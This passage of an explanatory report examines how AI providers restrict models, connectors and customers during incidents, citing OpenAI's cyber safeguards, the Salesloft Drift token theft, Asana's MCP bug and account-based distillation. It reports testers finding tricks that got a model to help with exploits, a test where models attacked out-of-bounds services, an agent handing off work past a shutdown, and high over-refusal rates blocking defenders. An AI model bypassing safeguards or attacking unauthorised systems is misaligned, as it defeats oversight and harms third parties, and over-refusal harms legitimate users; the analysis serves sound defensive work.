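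Astra's trained refusals alone miss some requests. In a test using cybersecurity prompts that automated attackers had written to trick earlier GPT models, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so about one in twelve still worked on Astra. OpenAI chose difficult prompts and ran the test without the classifiers, so the public service should miss far fewer. OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new tricks that got the model to help with exploits even with the safeguards on. OpenAI says it has countered these tricks. Four outside companies found no tricks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass.

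Legitimate security work suffers too. Defenders often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small demonstration that a flaw is real, before deciding what to repair first. OpenAI measured how many such tasks its models completed under the standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders.

| Defensive task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
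|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised test attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra can do 92% of the proof-of-concept tasks, so the safeguards lower its score by nearly 90 percentage points. OpenAI intends much of this blocking, because a working exploit is just as useful to a criminal. But defenders without special access lose almost all use of the skill. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were already refusing many defenders' requests at high rates before Astra's release.

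SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's biology safeguards and found that they refused 82.9% of the requests it thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. Astra's newer safeguards missed about half as many dangerous requests but wrongly blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones.

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that safeguards block can be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. At the rates SecureBio measured for Astra, the safeguards would stop 83 harmful requests, miss 17, and block about 4,700 harmless ones. Test questions are usually harder than everyday traffic, so a real service would probably block fewer harmless requests, but even a false refusal rate of 1% would block about 1,000. Switching off a tool also disrupts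 harmless uses, but it doesn't require guessing about individual users.

### Who gets the fuller version

Providers can reduce the cost by suppressing a skill for the public and restoring it for people they have checked. In August 2026 OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, while Red adds models trained for security research, including simulated attacks. The rules had become fairly intricate by late November, when OpenAI listed these levels of access:

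| Model | Public | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but Red is open only to approved businesses, with some exceptions. OpenAI reviews the applicant's identity and intended work, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass the access on to their own customers. The fuller version is off by default, and an administrator must enable it for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user then switches it on for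 a request.

Individuals also need a physical security key, which makes a stolen password less useful to an attacker. OpenAI has apologised for a vetting mistake that forced some users to verify themselves again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

The two tiers affect different layers of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system, with the standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. Blue removed the outer safeguards, but the model still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. An operator can turn an outer classifier on or off for one customer in moments. Changing a trained refusal usually requires a different model, although OpenAI gave Astra a stricter mode that OpenAI can enable for risky accounts.

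Users with fuller access also run the risk that the model attacks something they never authorised. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident. It gives the model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with services that are easy to break into but out of bounds. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist version of Astra that appeared in November, attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when safety instructions were added. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved networks, so stolen credentials alone should not be enough to use the model from elsewhere.

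A provider has to repeat much of this work for each new model. OpenAI trains separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, because the patterns differ. By contrast, a rule that blocks "send_email" would need no change when the office assistant moved from v1 to v2, provided the tool kept its name. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recent flaws in Chrome and its code engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In early testing, however, it was less resistant to attempts to bypass its rules. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions, and concedes that they limit some legitimate research and make the new model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security tasks.

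Users can also get around a restriction on a skill by switching models. Hugging Face's responders did this in July when commercial models blocked their attack data. An attacker can do the same, so suppressing a skill in one provider's model contains only the harm that depends on that model being better than the alternatives.

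## When is it enough to cut one connector?

Cutting one connector is enough when the harm depends on the connector's access and the responder cuts that access at its source. Anyone with a copy of the connector's credentials can use them without going through the AI system, so a switch inside the system may stop the agent without stopping someone who has stolen the credentials.

### How a connector gets its authority

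When the broker's employee first links her mailbox to the office assistant, the mail service asks her to log in and lists the permissions the assistant requests, such as reading and sending email. Her approval is called a grant. An authorization server, which may belong to the mail service or to another company, then issues an access token to the agent program. An engineer who contributed to the rules for such connections writes on Arcade's site that an access token might last 15 minutes.

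The program often also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the employee again. If a responder revokes only the access token, the program may fetch another within seconds, so the responder has to revoke the refresh token or the grant behind it.

This arrangement follows OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user on another without learning the user's password. Some connectors instead use a service account, which an administrator sets up for software rather than a person and which may have access to a whole company's data. Others use an API key, a long-lived secret that a customer copies from one service into another. To cancel the key, someone usually has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

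Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that outside services use to offer tools to agents. An MCP server is the program that presents the tools and carries out the calls. The protocol's current access rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 28, 2026), require each server to check that a token was issued for that server and to refuse any other, so a token stolen from a calendar server won't work at a payments server.

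The server also must not pass the agent's token to any other service. An MCP server that connects to a separate mail service therefore needs its own credential for that service, and revoking the agent's token leaves this second credential working.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the specification doesn't cover how the authorization server works internally, so the time it takes for withdrawing a grant to have an effect varies between products. An MCP server that communicates with the agent program through a local channel should take its credentials from the computer's own settings, so a company's central login system may have nothing to revoke.

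A responder might try to narrow a connector's permission instead of cutting it, for example by letting the assistant read email but not send it. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, the server should return an error at the next attempt to send, naming the missing permission. An agent program acting for a user should then request a new token that includes it. The broker's employee may well click "approve" because she wants her renewal statements to go out. The narrower permission holds only if the authorization server refuses to issue the new token, or if the MCP server applies its own ban through the local policy that, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, it enforces in addition to checking the token.

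### Five places to cut

| Place | Who can act | What stops at once | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | Administrator of the AI product | The agent's calls to that tool | Other tools that use the same credential |
| The connector in the AI product | Provider, tenant's administrator, often the user | All the agent's calls through that connector | The credential itself, if nobody revokes it |
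| The grant at the identity provider | Customer's login administrators | The issue of new tokens | Tokens already issued, and API keys from elsewhere |
| The credential at the outside service | That service or the customer's administrator there | Every use of the credential, including a thief's | Other credentials that reach the same data |
| The vendor's whole integration | The outside service, or the vendor | Every customer's link between the two companies | The vendor's links to other services |

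The fourth row holds only if the outside service checks whether a token has been revoked. If the service accepts tokens until they expire, revocation takes effect only after the delay described earlier for hour-long tokens.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud services running, offers detailed controls over single tools. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, administrators can set global rules that allow a tool, deny it or make the agent ask first. Administrators and authors can add rules for one custom agent, and any user can add rules for one conversation, or thread, but these narrower rules can only allow. When the agent calls a tool, the software applies its controls in this order:

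1. A hook, which is a customer's own script or a language model acting as a judge, can allow the call, deny it or send it to a user. Its decision overrides everything below.
2. A global deny rule blocks the call.
3. An allow rule at any level lets the call through.
4. A global ask rule pauses the call for approval in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, the software approves it automatically.
5. If no rule matches, the default approval settings apply, followed by the run mode.

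A responder who chooses "ask" as a gentle restriction may restrict very little, because the agent might be in Autonomous mode or a user might already have allowed the tool in her own thread. A deny rule is stronger, but the responder can't limit it to one misbehaving agent. To restrict only that agent, she has to write a hook.

Hooks can also undo a deny rule. Only administrators can create them, and Microsoft logs every override, but a hook written months earlier could still let a blocked call through during an emergency. If the hook is a language model, its output can override the ban, which defeats much of the purpose of checking outside the model.

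A rule's wording can leave another gap. A pattern that begins with "bash" covers several command-line tools but not Python, so an agent that can't delete a database from the command line might delete it with a Python script.

### Withdrawing the grant

Many companies manage their employees' logins through an identity provider, and some providers now manage AI agents' access too. One of them, Okta, advertises a "kill switch" for agents, but explains in a support article that the switch is a manual procedure. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

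Nothing the agent does triggers the switch, so customers who want a quick response have to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the staff who respond. Automatic triggers are on Okta's product roadmap.

Okta is more confident in its product announcement, where it promises that it can "instantly revoke all access tokens" and so deactivate an agent across a customer's whole business. The two accounts can both be true if the administrator also revokes existing tokens, a fourth step that would be easy to miss during an incident. Okta's comparison of two products lists the switch under the fuller one, Okta for AI Agents, but not under Agent SSO, which registers agents and controls what they can connect to.

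An identity provider can withdraw only the access it manages, but MCP may bring more connectors under the provider's control. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a post on the developer blog rohitraj.tech, describes an extension released on June 18 that lets an identity provider grant access to every approved MCP server when an employee logs in. If the identity provider issues all the grants, an administrator should be able to stop new ones there too.

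### The Salesloft Drift compromise

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, its owner, also sells a separate platform for sales teams. Drift held tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, above all Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support tickets.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* publishes the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated. From March to June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connectors.

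*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between August 8 and at least August 18. The attackers exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords and keys to other services. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). FINRA, which oversees U.S. brokerage firms, later said that more than 700 organisations were affected, omitting Google's "potentially".

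The network company Cloudflare, one of the victims, reconstructed the theft from its logs (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers first used the stolen credential on August 12 and spent several days learning how Cloudflare's support records were organised. On August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. No manual switch would have interrupted the copying, but an alarm about the unfamiliar logins might have given Cloudflare more than four days to act.

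Salesloft detected the problem on August 19 and at first believed it affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. The restrictions then widened in stages.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut | What was still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce | Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | Drift's access to other services |
| August 25 | Cloudflare | Its Drift account and secrets, and all Salesloft software | Customers' keys in the stolen support cases |
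| August 28 | Google | Tokens for Drift Email, and Drift's link to Google Workspace | API keys at other services |
| August 28 | Salesforce | Every Salesloft integration, including those unrelated to Drift | API keys at other services |
| September 5 | Salesloft | The whole of Drift | API keys that customers had not yet revoked |

According to CyberScoop, Google said the attacks stopped once the two companies revoked access on August 20. The revocation closed the Salesforce route, but it is hard to tell how much theft it prevented, because the last theft Google had dated was two days earlier. It also came too late for companies whose data had already been stolen. Cloudflare learned it was a victim only on August 23, three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens.

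On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token that Drift stored as compromised. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* calls Salesloft's earlier assurance wrong.

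Salesloft's first restriction was too narrow because it covered only the service where people had seen thefts. It would have been safer to cut off every service whose tokens Drift stored, because the attackers could have taken them all. Google reported no misuse of the email tokens after August 9, so leaving them active for eight extra days may have done no harm, but nobody had ruled out that risk on August 20.

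No single company could close every route. Salesloft could invalidate the affected OAuth tokens by replacing the central keys that Drift used to identify itself to other services. But it couldn't cancel API keys that customers had created in those outside services, so Clari/Salesloft told the customers to revoke them in each service themselves. Taking Drift offline stopped the chatbot and its features, but a thief didn't need Drift running to use a copied API key.

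Salesforce first disabled only Drift's connections, then cut the link to Salesloft for everyone. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, quotes the company's statement that no Salesloft app could connect "until further notice". According to the log in Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), the link to its sales platform, which is separate from Drift, was restored on September 7, ten days later. Until then, the platform's users could not exchange records with Salesforce, and their sales forecasts were out of date or inaccessible. Salesloft then had to help each customer reconcile its data before synchronisation could resume.

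Investigators found no sign that the attackers had done more than limited reconnaissance in the sales platform. In hindsight the wider cut was unnecessary, but on August 28 Mandiant had not yet verified that the platform was technically separate from Drift. Restoring service took longer than cutting it. Drift came back on September 16 with basic chat and reporting functions, and Salesloft reconnected outside services gradually.

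A more precise restriction was available. Clari/Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a published list of network addresses. If a customer's outside service had accepted Drift's credentials only from those addresses, it would have blocked requests from the attackers' known machines while the chatbot kept working. This protection would fail if the attackers sent requests from inside Drift's own cloud environment, which they had already entered.

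### Stolen credentials and other routes

Suppose a thief copies the token that links tenant T's mailbox to the office assistant. Cutting T's mail connector inside the assistant blocks 8 of the 20,800 tuples but none of the thief's requests, because the tuples describe only requests that pass through the assistant and the thief goes straight to the mail service. Revoking T's grant and tokens at the mail service ends both the assistant's and the thief's access to the mailbox, while T keeps its calendar, files and payments. A connector is a good unit of containment here because everything the thief can do depends on one credential.

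A switch inside the AI product is more reliable if the agent never holds the credential. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar recommends "sealed" tools, in which the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters, while a separate process holds the credential and calls the outside service. An attacker who takes control of the agent can misuse the tool while it is on, but has no credential to steal, so switching the tool off ends their access to it. McKerchar found no single project that fully provides this.

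A breach at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, shows the opposite case. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that attackers breached the company's Console, which manages users' keys for AI providers, on October 16. Affected users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. The breach may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

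Disconnecting OpenCode would not have stopped the charges, because a thief could use the keys directly with the providers. The day after the attack, OpenCode advised affected users to revoke and replace their keys. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag recommends separate keys for each project and spending caps at the provider. These measures would limit the loss before anyone notices the theft.

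Cutting one connector does much less to contain an incident when the same data can leave by another route. In the broker's incident, the customer database had its own mailing function, so the provider would also have to cut the database connector or restrict what the agent does with client records wherever it finds them.

Stolen data can contain credentials that give attackers access to other systems. The support cases that the attackers copied from Cloudflare included text pasted in by customers, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens there. Revoking Drift's credential would not have disabled those tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity linked to them. It also disconnected all other outside services from its Salesforce account, then reconnected them one by one with new secrets.

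The software company Notion cut off a whole vendor more quickly in November 2026. It used Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, to classify users' queries and generate some answers. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Fireworks disclosed a break-in on the evening of November 2, when its developers believed the attackers had reached only artificial test data. Notion cut the connection the next morning and deleted its files from Fireworks' systems.

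On November 6, Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked. Two days later the companies had a confirmed list, which included transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI from less than 1% of workspaces. Notion had cut the connector early, without relying on the first estimate, so it had no connector left to close when the estimate changed. But the attackers already had the transcripts, and users who had typed passwords or API keys into those chats still had to change them at the services that issued them.

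## Can a restriction be confined to one customer?

A provider can confine a restriction to one customer if the fault stays within that customer's part of the service and the customer can't return under another name. The first condition depends mostly on how the provider separates its customers from one another.

### Three ways to separate tenants

The most expensive arrangement gives each customer, or tenant, its own servers and database. In a cheaper one, tenants share machines, but the provider encrypts each tenant's stored data with a different key. In the cheapest, tenants share everything, and the software identifies the tenant by an ID attached to each record and request.

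| Arrangement | How a responder isolates tenant T | How a fault can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| Separate infrastructure | Shut down T's servers or cut their network connection | Through the updates, login service and control plane that all tenants share |
| Shared machines, separate keys | Disable T's key, which makes its stored data unreadable | Through data the service has already decrypted, such as copies in a search index |
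| Shared everything, tenant ID | Refuse every request that carries T's ID | Through any code that omits or misreads the ID |

Many services mix these arrangements, for example by giving each tenant its own database but running everyone's requests on the same model servers. A model doesn't retain one tenant's request when it answers the next, unless the provider trains it on those requests. But AI products often keep other copies of customers' data, including search indexes, saved answers and notes an agent writes for its own later use. Each copy needs the same separation as the original database.

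Suppose the office assistant saves answers to common questions so that the model doesn't have to generate them again. An engineer files each answer under the text of the question and forgets to include the tenant ID. The broker's employee asks which clients are behind on their payments. An hour later someone at another company asks the same question and gets the broker's list.

Suspending T would block all 52 of its tuples but wouldn't stop this leak, because the request comes from another tenant. The tenant entry in a tuple records who is asking, not whose data the answer contains. To contain the leak, the provider needs to record the data's owner on every saved answer, as a second scope key. Without that key, it has to switch off saved answers for everyone.

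tianpan.co's *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* argues that most real incidents call for a restriction on particular tenants, because AI faults rarely affect all customers equally. A damaged search index may harm only the tenant it belongs to, and a change to the model's instructions may break a format that only one customer uses. The post gives no count of incidents to support "most". It does make a useful point about detection: average quality can stay level while the service gets much worse for one group, so the provider has to measure quality separately for each group to know whom to restrict.

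### Stopping part of a tenant's work

Suspending all of T is often more than an incident requires. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" with four scopes: a single request, a session, one agent instance or an entire tenant. MuleSoft says that most platforms can only stop an agent by shutting down software it shares with other agents, which stops the healthy ones too.

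In the broker's incident, blocking a single request would stop one email. Blocking the session would stop the rest of the mailing while the broker's other employees carried on working. That would be enough if the cause were a planted document that only this agent had read, but not if it were a bug in the agent program, because the next employee to request a mailing would start a new session with the same bug. Stopping one instance may not be enough either, because a new one can start from the same specification, and the agent may already have handed over its work, as one of OpenAI's agents did in July.

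MuleSoft tries to close some of these routes. Its agents reach models through gateways called model proxies. When an operator quarantines an instance, every proxy refuses its traffic and neighbouring agents reject its requests, so retrying through another proxy should fail. The switch also records who intervened, when, at what scope and what the intervention affected, in a log designed to reveal tampering.

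MuleSoft also says that a single "Restore" command returns the agent to the exact state it was in before the freeze, so a false alarm interrupts its work for only a few seconds. If so, responders could reasonably freeze an agent on suspicion. But this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the interruption would be that short only if somebody recognised the false alarm almost at once. Circumstances may also have changed while the agent was frozen. Someone may have taken the meeting slot it was about to book, or a colleague may have sent the same invoice by hand.

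A tenant's own administrator can restrict part of the organisation too, but an employee's membership of another group can override the restriction. Kindo's *Tool Action Access Controls* describes permissions on its platform for business agents, which can be set for the whole organisation, for groups of users and for individuals. When someone belongs to several groups, the most permissive rule applies. If the broker used Kindo and switched off email for its claims team, an employee who also belonged to a sales team with email access could still send email.

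To stop her, the administrator can disable the email tool for the whole organisation, and no group can override that setting. If a setting only makes tools unavailable by default, a group can still grant access. An administrator in a hurry might confuse the two settings.

A Kindo user can block a tool for themselves, but the block applies only in Kindo's own chats and agents. If the user connects another AI application to Kindo through MCP, the organisation's approval setting applies instead. Administrators can't change that setting in the web application and have to contact a Kindo representative. Disabling the tool for the whole organisation is quicker and works in both cases, but it also blocks the tool for everyone else.

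### When one customer's requests reached another's data

Asana, a project management software company, had to stop a service for every customer because of a fault in how it kept their data separate. On May 1, 2025, it released an MCP server that let customers' AI applications read and search their Asana data. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that the server had a bug, apparently from its first release, that could show one organisation's data to MCP users in another.

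The bug let a user reach only the kinds of data that her own permissions covered, such as projects and tasks, but some of that data might belong to other companies. Lee Neely, in a newsletter from the security training organisation SANS (2025), attributes the flaw to incomplete enforcement of access controls. The bug affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

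Asana found the bug on June 4, after the server had been running for 34 days. It said it took the server down immediately and then promptly fixed the code. The server stayed offline until June 17. Asana said there had been no hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another company's information.

No customer had done anything wrong, so Asana had no obvious one to suspend. Suspending company A's use of the server would have stopped A's employees from seeing other companies' data, but company B's employees might still have seen A's. Asana had to stop all requests by switching off the server to protect every connected company without repairing the code.

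Written as a tuple, this was a connector restriction, (any, MCP server, any, any, any), which applied to every tenant but only to the MCP server. Customers who had opted in to the server lost their AI connection for about twelve days, and the status notice did not report an outage in the rest of Asana's product. More than 99% of customers were unaffected, so shutting down all of Asana would have caused much more disruption for little benefit.

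Asana acted faster than it informed its customers. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status notices, shows that Asana described the outage as maintenance on June 5. The notices first mentioned a bug on June 16, the same day Asana wrote to the customers whose data might have been exposed. For those eleven days, Asana had not warned customers who had received somebody else's data to look for it.

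Before the shutdown, an AI application might have put another company's tasks into a summary that a user then pasted into a report. Asana therefore asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. It also required each customer to reconnect manually, which let administrators decide when to trust the server again.

Asana now lets some customers block or allow individual MCP clients, the applications that connect to its server. This would help a customer whose own AI application was misbehaving, but it would not have protected customers from the 2025 bug, because the requests that exposed their data came from other companies' applications.

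A flaw disclosed in September 2025 threatened the boundary between tenants in Microsoft's Entra ID, the identity provider that many organisations use for Microsoft's office software and cloud services. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an older interface did not properly check which tenant a certain kind of internal credential came from. An attacker with an account in one tenant could have impersonated users in almost any other, including its most powerful administrators.

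Even an administrator who could disable every account in her tenant couldn't have repaired this check, because it ran in Microsoft's software. Her access rules wouldn't have stopped the attack either, because these credentials bypassed them. Mollema reported the flaw in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it for all tenants within days. Microsoft said it had found no sign of abuse, but Mollema pointed out that reading another tenant's data this way would have left no record in that tenant's logs.

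Asana could leave its main product running while it repaired one server. That is harder with Entra ID, because many other services rely on it to establish who belongs to which tenant. Shutting it down would have locked out customers everywhere. Correcting the faulty check was the better restriction because it blocked forged requests and left ordinary logins working.

### Return under new accounts

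Even when the provider's software separates tenants perfectly, a suspension applies only to an account. If the person or company behind it can open another account, the software will treat them as a new tenant.

Anthropic described a large-scale case of this problem in February 2026. It accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which here means collecting answers from its Claude models and training their own models to produce similar ones. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

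The attribution and the totals come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. By those totals, though, suspending single accounts would achieve little against an operation of this kind. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which an ordinary busy user might reach. Suspending one account would remove about 0.004% of the total.

Anthropic said that the companies used commercial proxy services, which resell access to its models and conceal where users are. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with traffic from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Banning 500 accounts a day doesn't reduce a network's capacity if the network opens 500 new ones a day.

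The provider can instead try to identify accounts with a common owner and suspend them together, which leaves the owner with fewer replacements. Shared payment details, shared network addresses or unusually similar requests may indicate a common owner. The scope of the restriction then depends on the provider's judgement about likely ownership. If the provider links accounts by network address, it may also suspend all the students at a university that connects through a single address.

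Another option is to make accounts harder to open. Anthropic tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. Students and small companies must also pass the extra checks. A determined company can still hire people with real identities to open accounts, so verification makes returning harder but not impossible.

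### One unit of a large customer

Even when a provider knows who the customer is, the customer may be too large to treat as one unit. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defence. The restriction covered specified subscriptions, which are accounts within a customer's larger arrangement with Microsoft. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

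Microsoft had opened a review after *The Guardian* reported on August 6 that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had examined its own business records without reading the customer's content. He said the records supported parts of the report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

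Microsoft could act without reading the recordings because it already logged which subscription used which service. A subscription is therefore a convenient unit to restrict, but it is only an administrative label. The ministry might be able to do the same work under another subscription, and Microsoft would then have to recognise the pattern again from its records of storage and computing use.

The announcement also came seven weeks after the first report. *The Guardian* wrote that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of that report and, according to the paper's sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, the restriction ended Microsoft's own part in the surveillance, which matters for a company enforcing its terms, but it couldn't prevent the unit from continuing elsewhere with a copy of the data.

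### One customer with many users

A customer may also have thousands of users of its own. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, bought access to OpenAI's models and offered them to software developers alongside models from other companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI intended to end the arrangement and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter, by then part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

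OpenAI was concerned about the customer's owner, but the shutoff would have affected the developers. A provider can ask a customer like Cursor to attach an end-user identifier to every request, then block one abusive user without disconnecting the rest. That works when one user is the problem and the customer can be trusted to supply honest identifiers, but here OpenAI distrusted the customer itself.

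OpenAI reduced the disruption by giving 76 days' notice, which it described as the maximum under the contract, and keeping existing models available during that time. It decided not to supply Cursor with future models. The planned restriction therefore applied only to Cursor's access to new models at first, and to all of Cursor's access from November.

Developers would have had several ways to keep working. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that they could enter their own OpenAI API keys in Cursor's settings and pay OpenAI directly. This would have worked for chat and agent requests, but not for automatic code completion, cloud agents or several other features. Developers could also install OpenAI's coding extension in Cursor or switch to another company's model.

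Under the first of these routes, a developer using her own key would still have received OpenAI's answers inside software that SpaceX owned. SpaceX would have lost access under Cursor's contract, and the developer would have had a direct contract with OpenAI, but OpenAI's and SpaceX's products would have remained connected. If OpenAI was mainly worried that SpaceX might collect the answers, a ban on Cursor's contract alone would not have removed that risk.

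Other suppliers were ready to replace OpenAI. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*, 2026). Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor (The Star, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, 2026). The disruption would probably have been modest for Cursor as a whole, but not for developers who had built their work around OpenAI's models.

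OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On November 12 it extended access without setting another deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, whose safe use OpenAI had given as one reason for leaving.

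The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX and its users may use the models and their outputs. Constantin adds that OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies. OpenAI may have restricted the use it feared without cutting off the customer. But neither company has published the protections, and Clubic notes that OpenAI didn't explain its change of mind, which revenue may have influenced as much as safeguards did.

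## How well do regional restrictions hold?

A regional restriction stops most people who don't try to get around it. It is much less effective against people who use a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through a computer somewhere else. It also doesn't affect harm that people cause from outside the region.

Its reach also depends on what the provider means by "region". Suppose an employee of the broker's Italian firm is on business in Zurich, Switzerland, and servers in Ireland handle her request to the office assistant. EU data protection law still covers what her firm does with its clients' records. She can keep using the assistant if the provider blocks users located in Italy, but not if it blocks customers with a registered address there.

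### Working out where a user is

Providers usually infer a user's location from information they already have.

| Clue | What it indicates | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address | Where a database places the user's internet connection | A VPN or a company network can make the user appear elsewhere, and a roaming phone often appears to be in its home country |
| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued it | People keep their cards when they move, and free users may not have given one |
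| Phone number | The country that issued it | People keep their numbers abroad or rent foreign ones |
| Device location | Where the phone or computer reports that it is | Users can refuse to share it or falsify it |

None of these clues reveals nationality, which is what the U.S. government's June order to Anthropic depended on.

Network addresses are the most common clue to a user's location because every request carries one. They identify a country more reliably than a town. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported in 2016 that MaxMind, which sells a location database, had assigned more than 600 million American addresses to a single default point on a Kansas farm, because it knew only that they were somewhere in the United States. The database would have been accurate enough for a restriction on the whole United States, but a restriction on Kansas would have applied to all of those addresses.

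A provider can combine the clues, but it must decide what to do when they conflict. If it blocks everyone with any link to Italy, it also blocks Italians who have moved to Canada. If it blocks only people whose clues all point to Italy, someone in Italy can get around the block with a VPN.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gained a picture-editing function on X, the social network xAI also owned. Users posted photographs of real people and told Grok to undress them, and Grok published the results in its replies. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it studied from the last week of December. About 2% of these appeared to show someone aged 18 or younger, based on an AI model's age estimates.

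The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

xAI's first restriction depended on payment. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that from January 9 Grok told users on X that they needed a subscription to create or edit images. The separate Grok app still made pictures for free, so a user who met this message on X could simply open the app.

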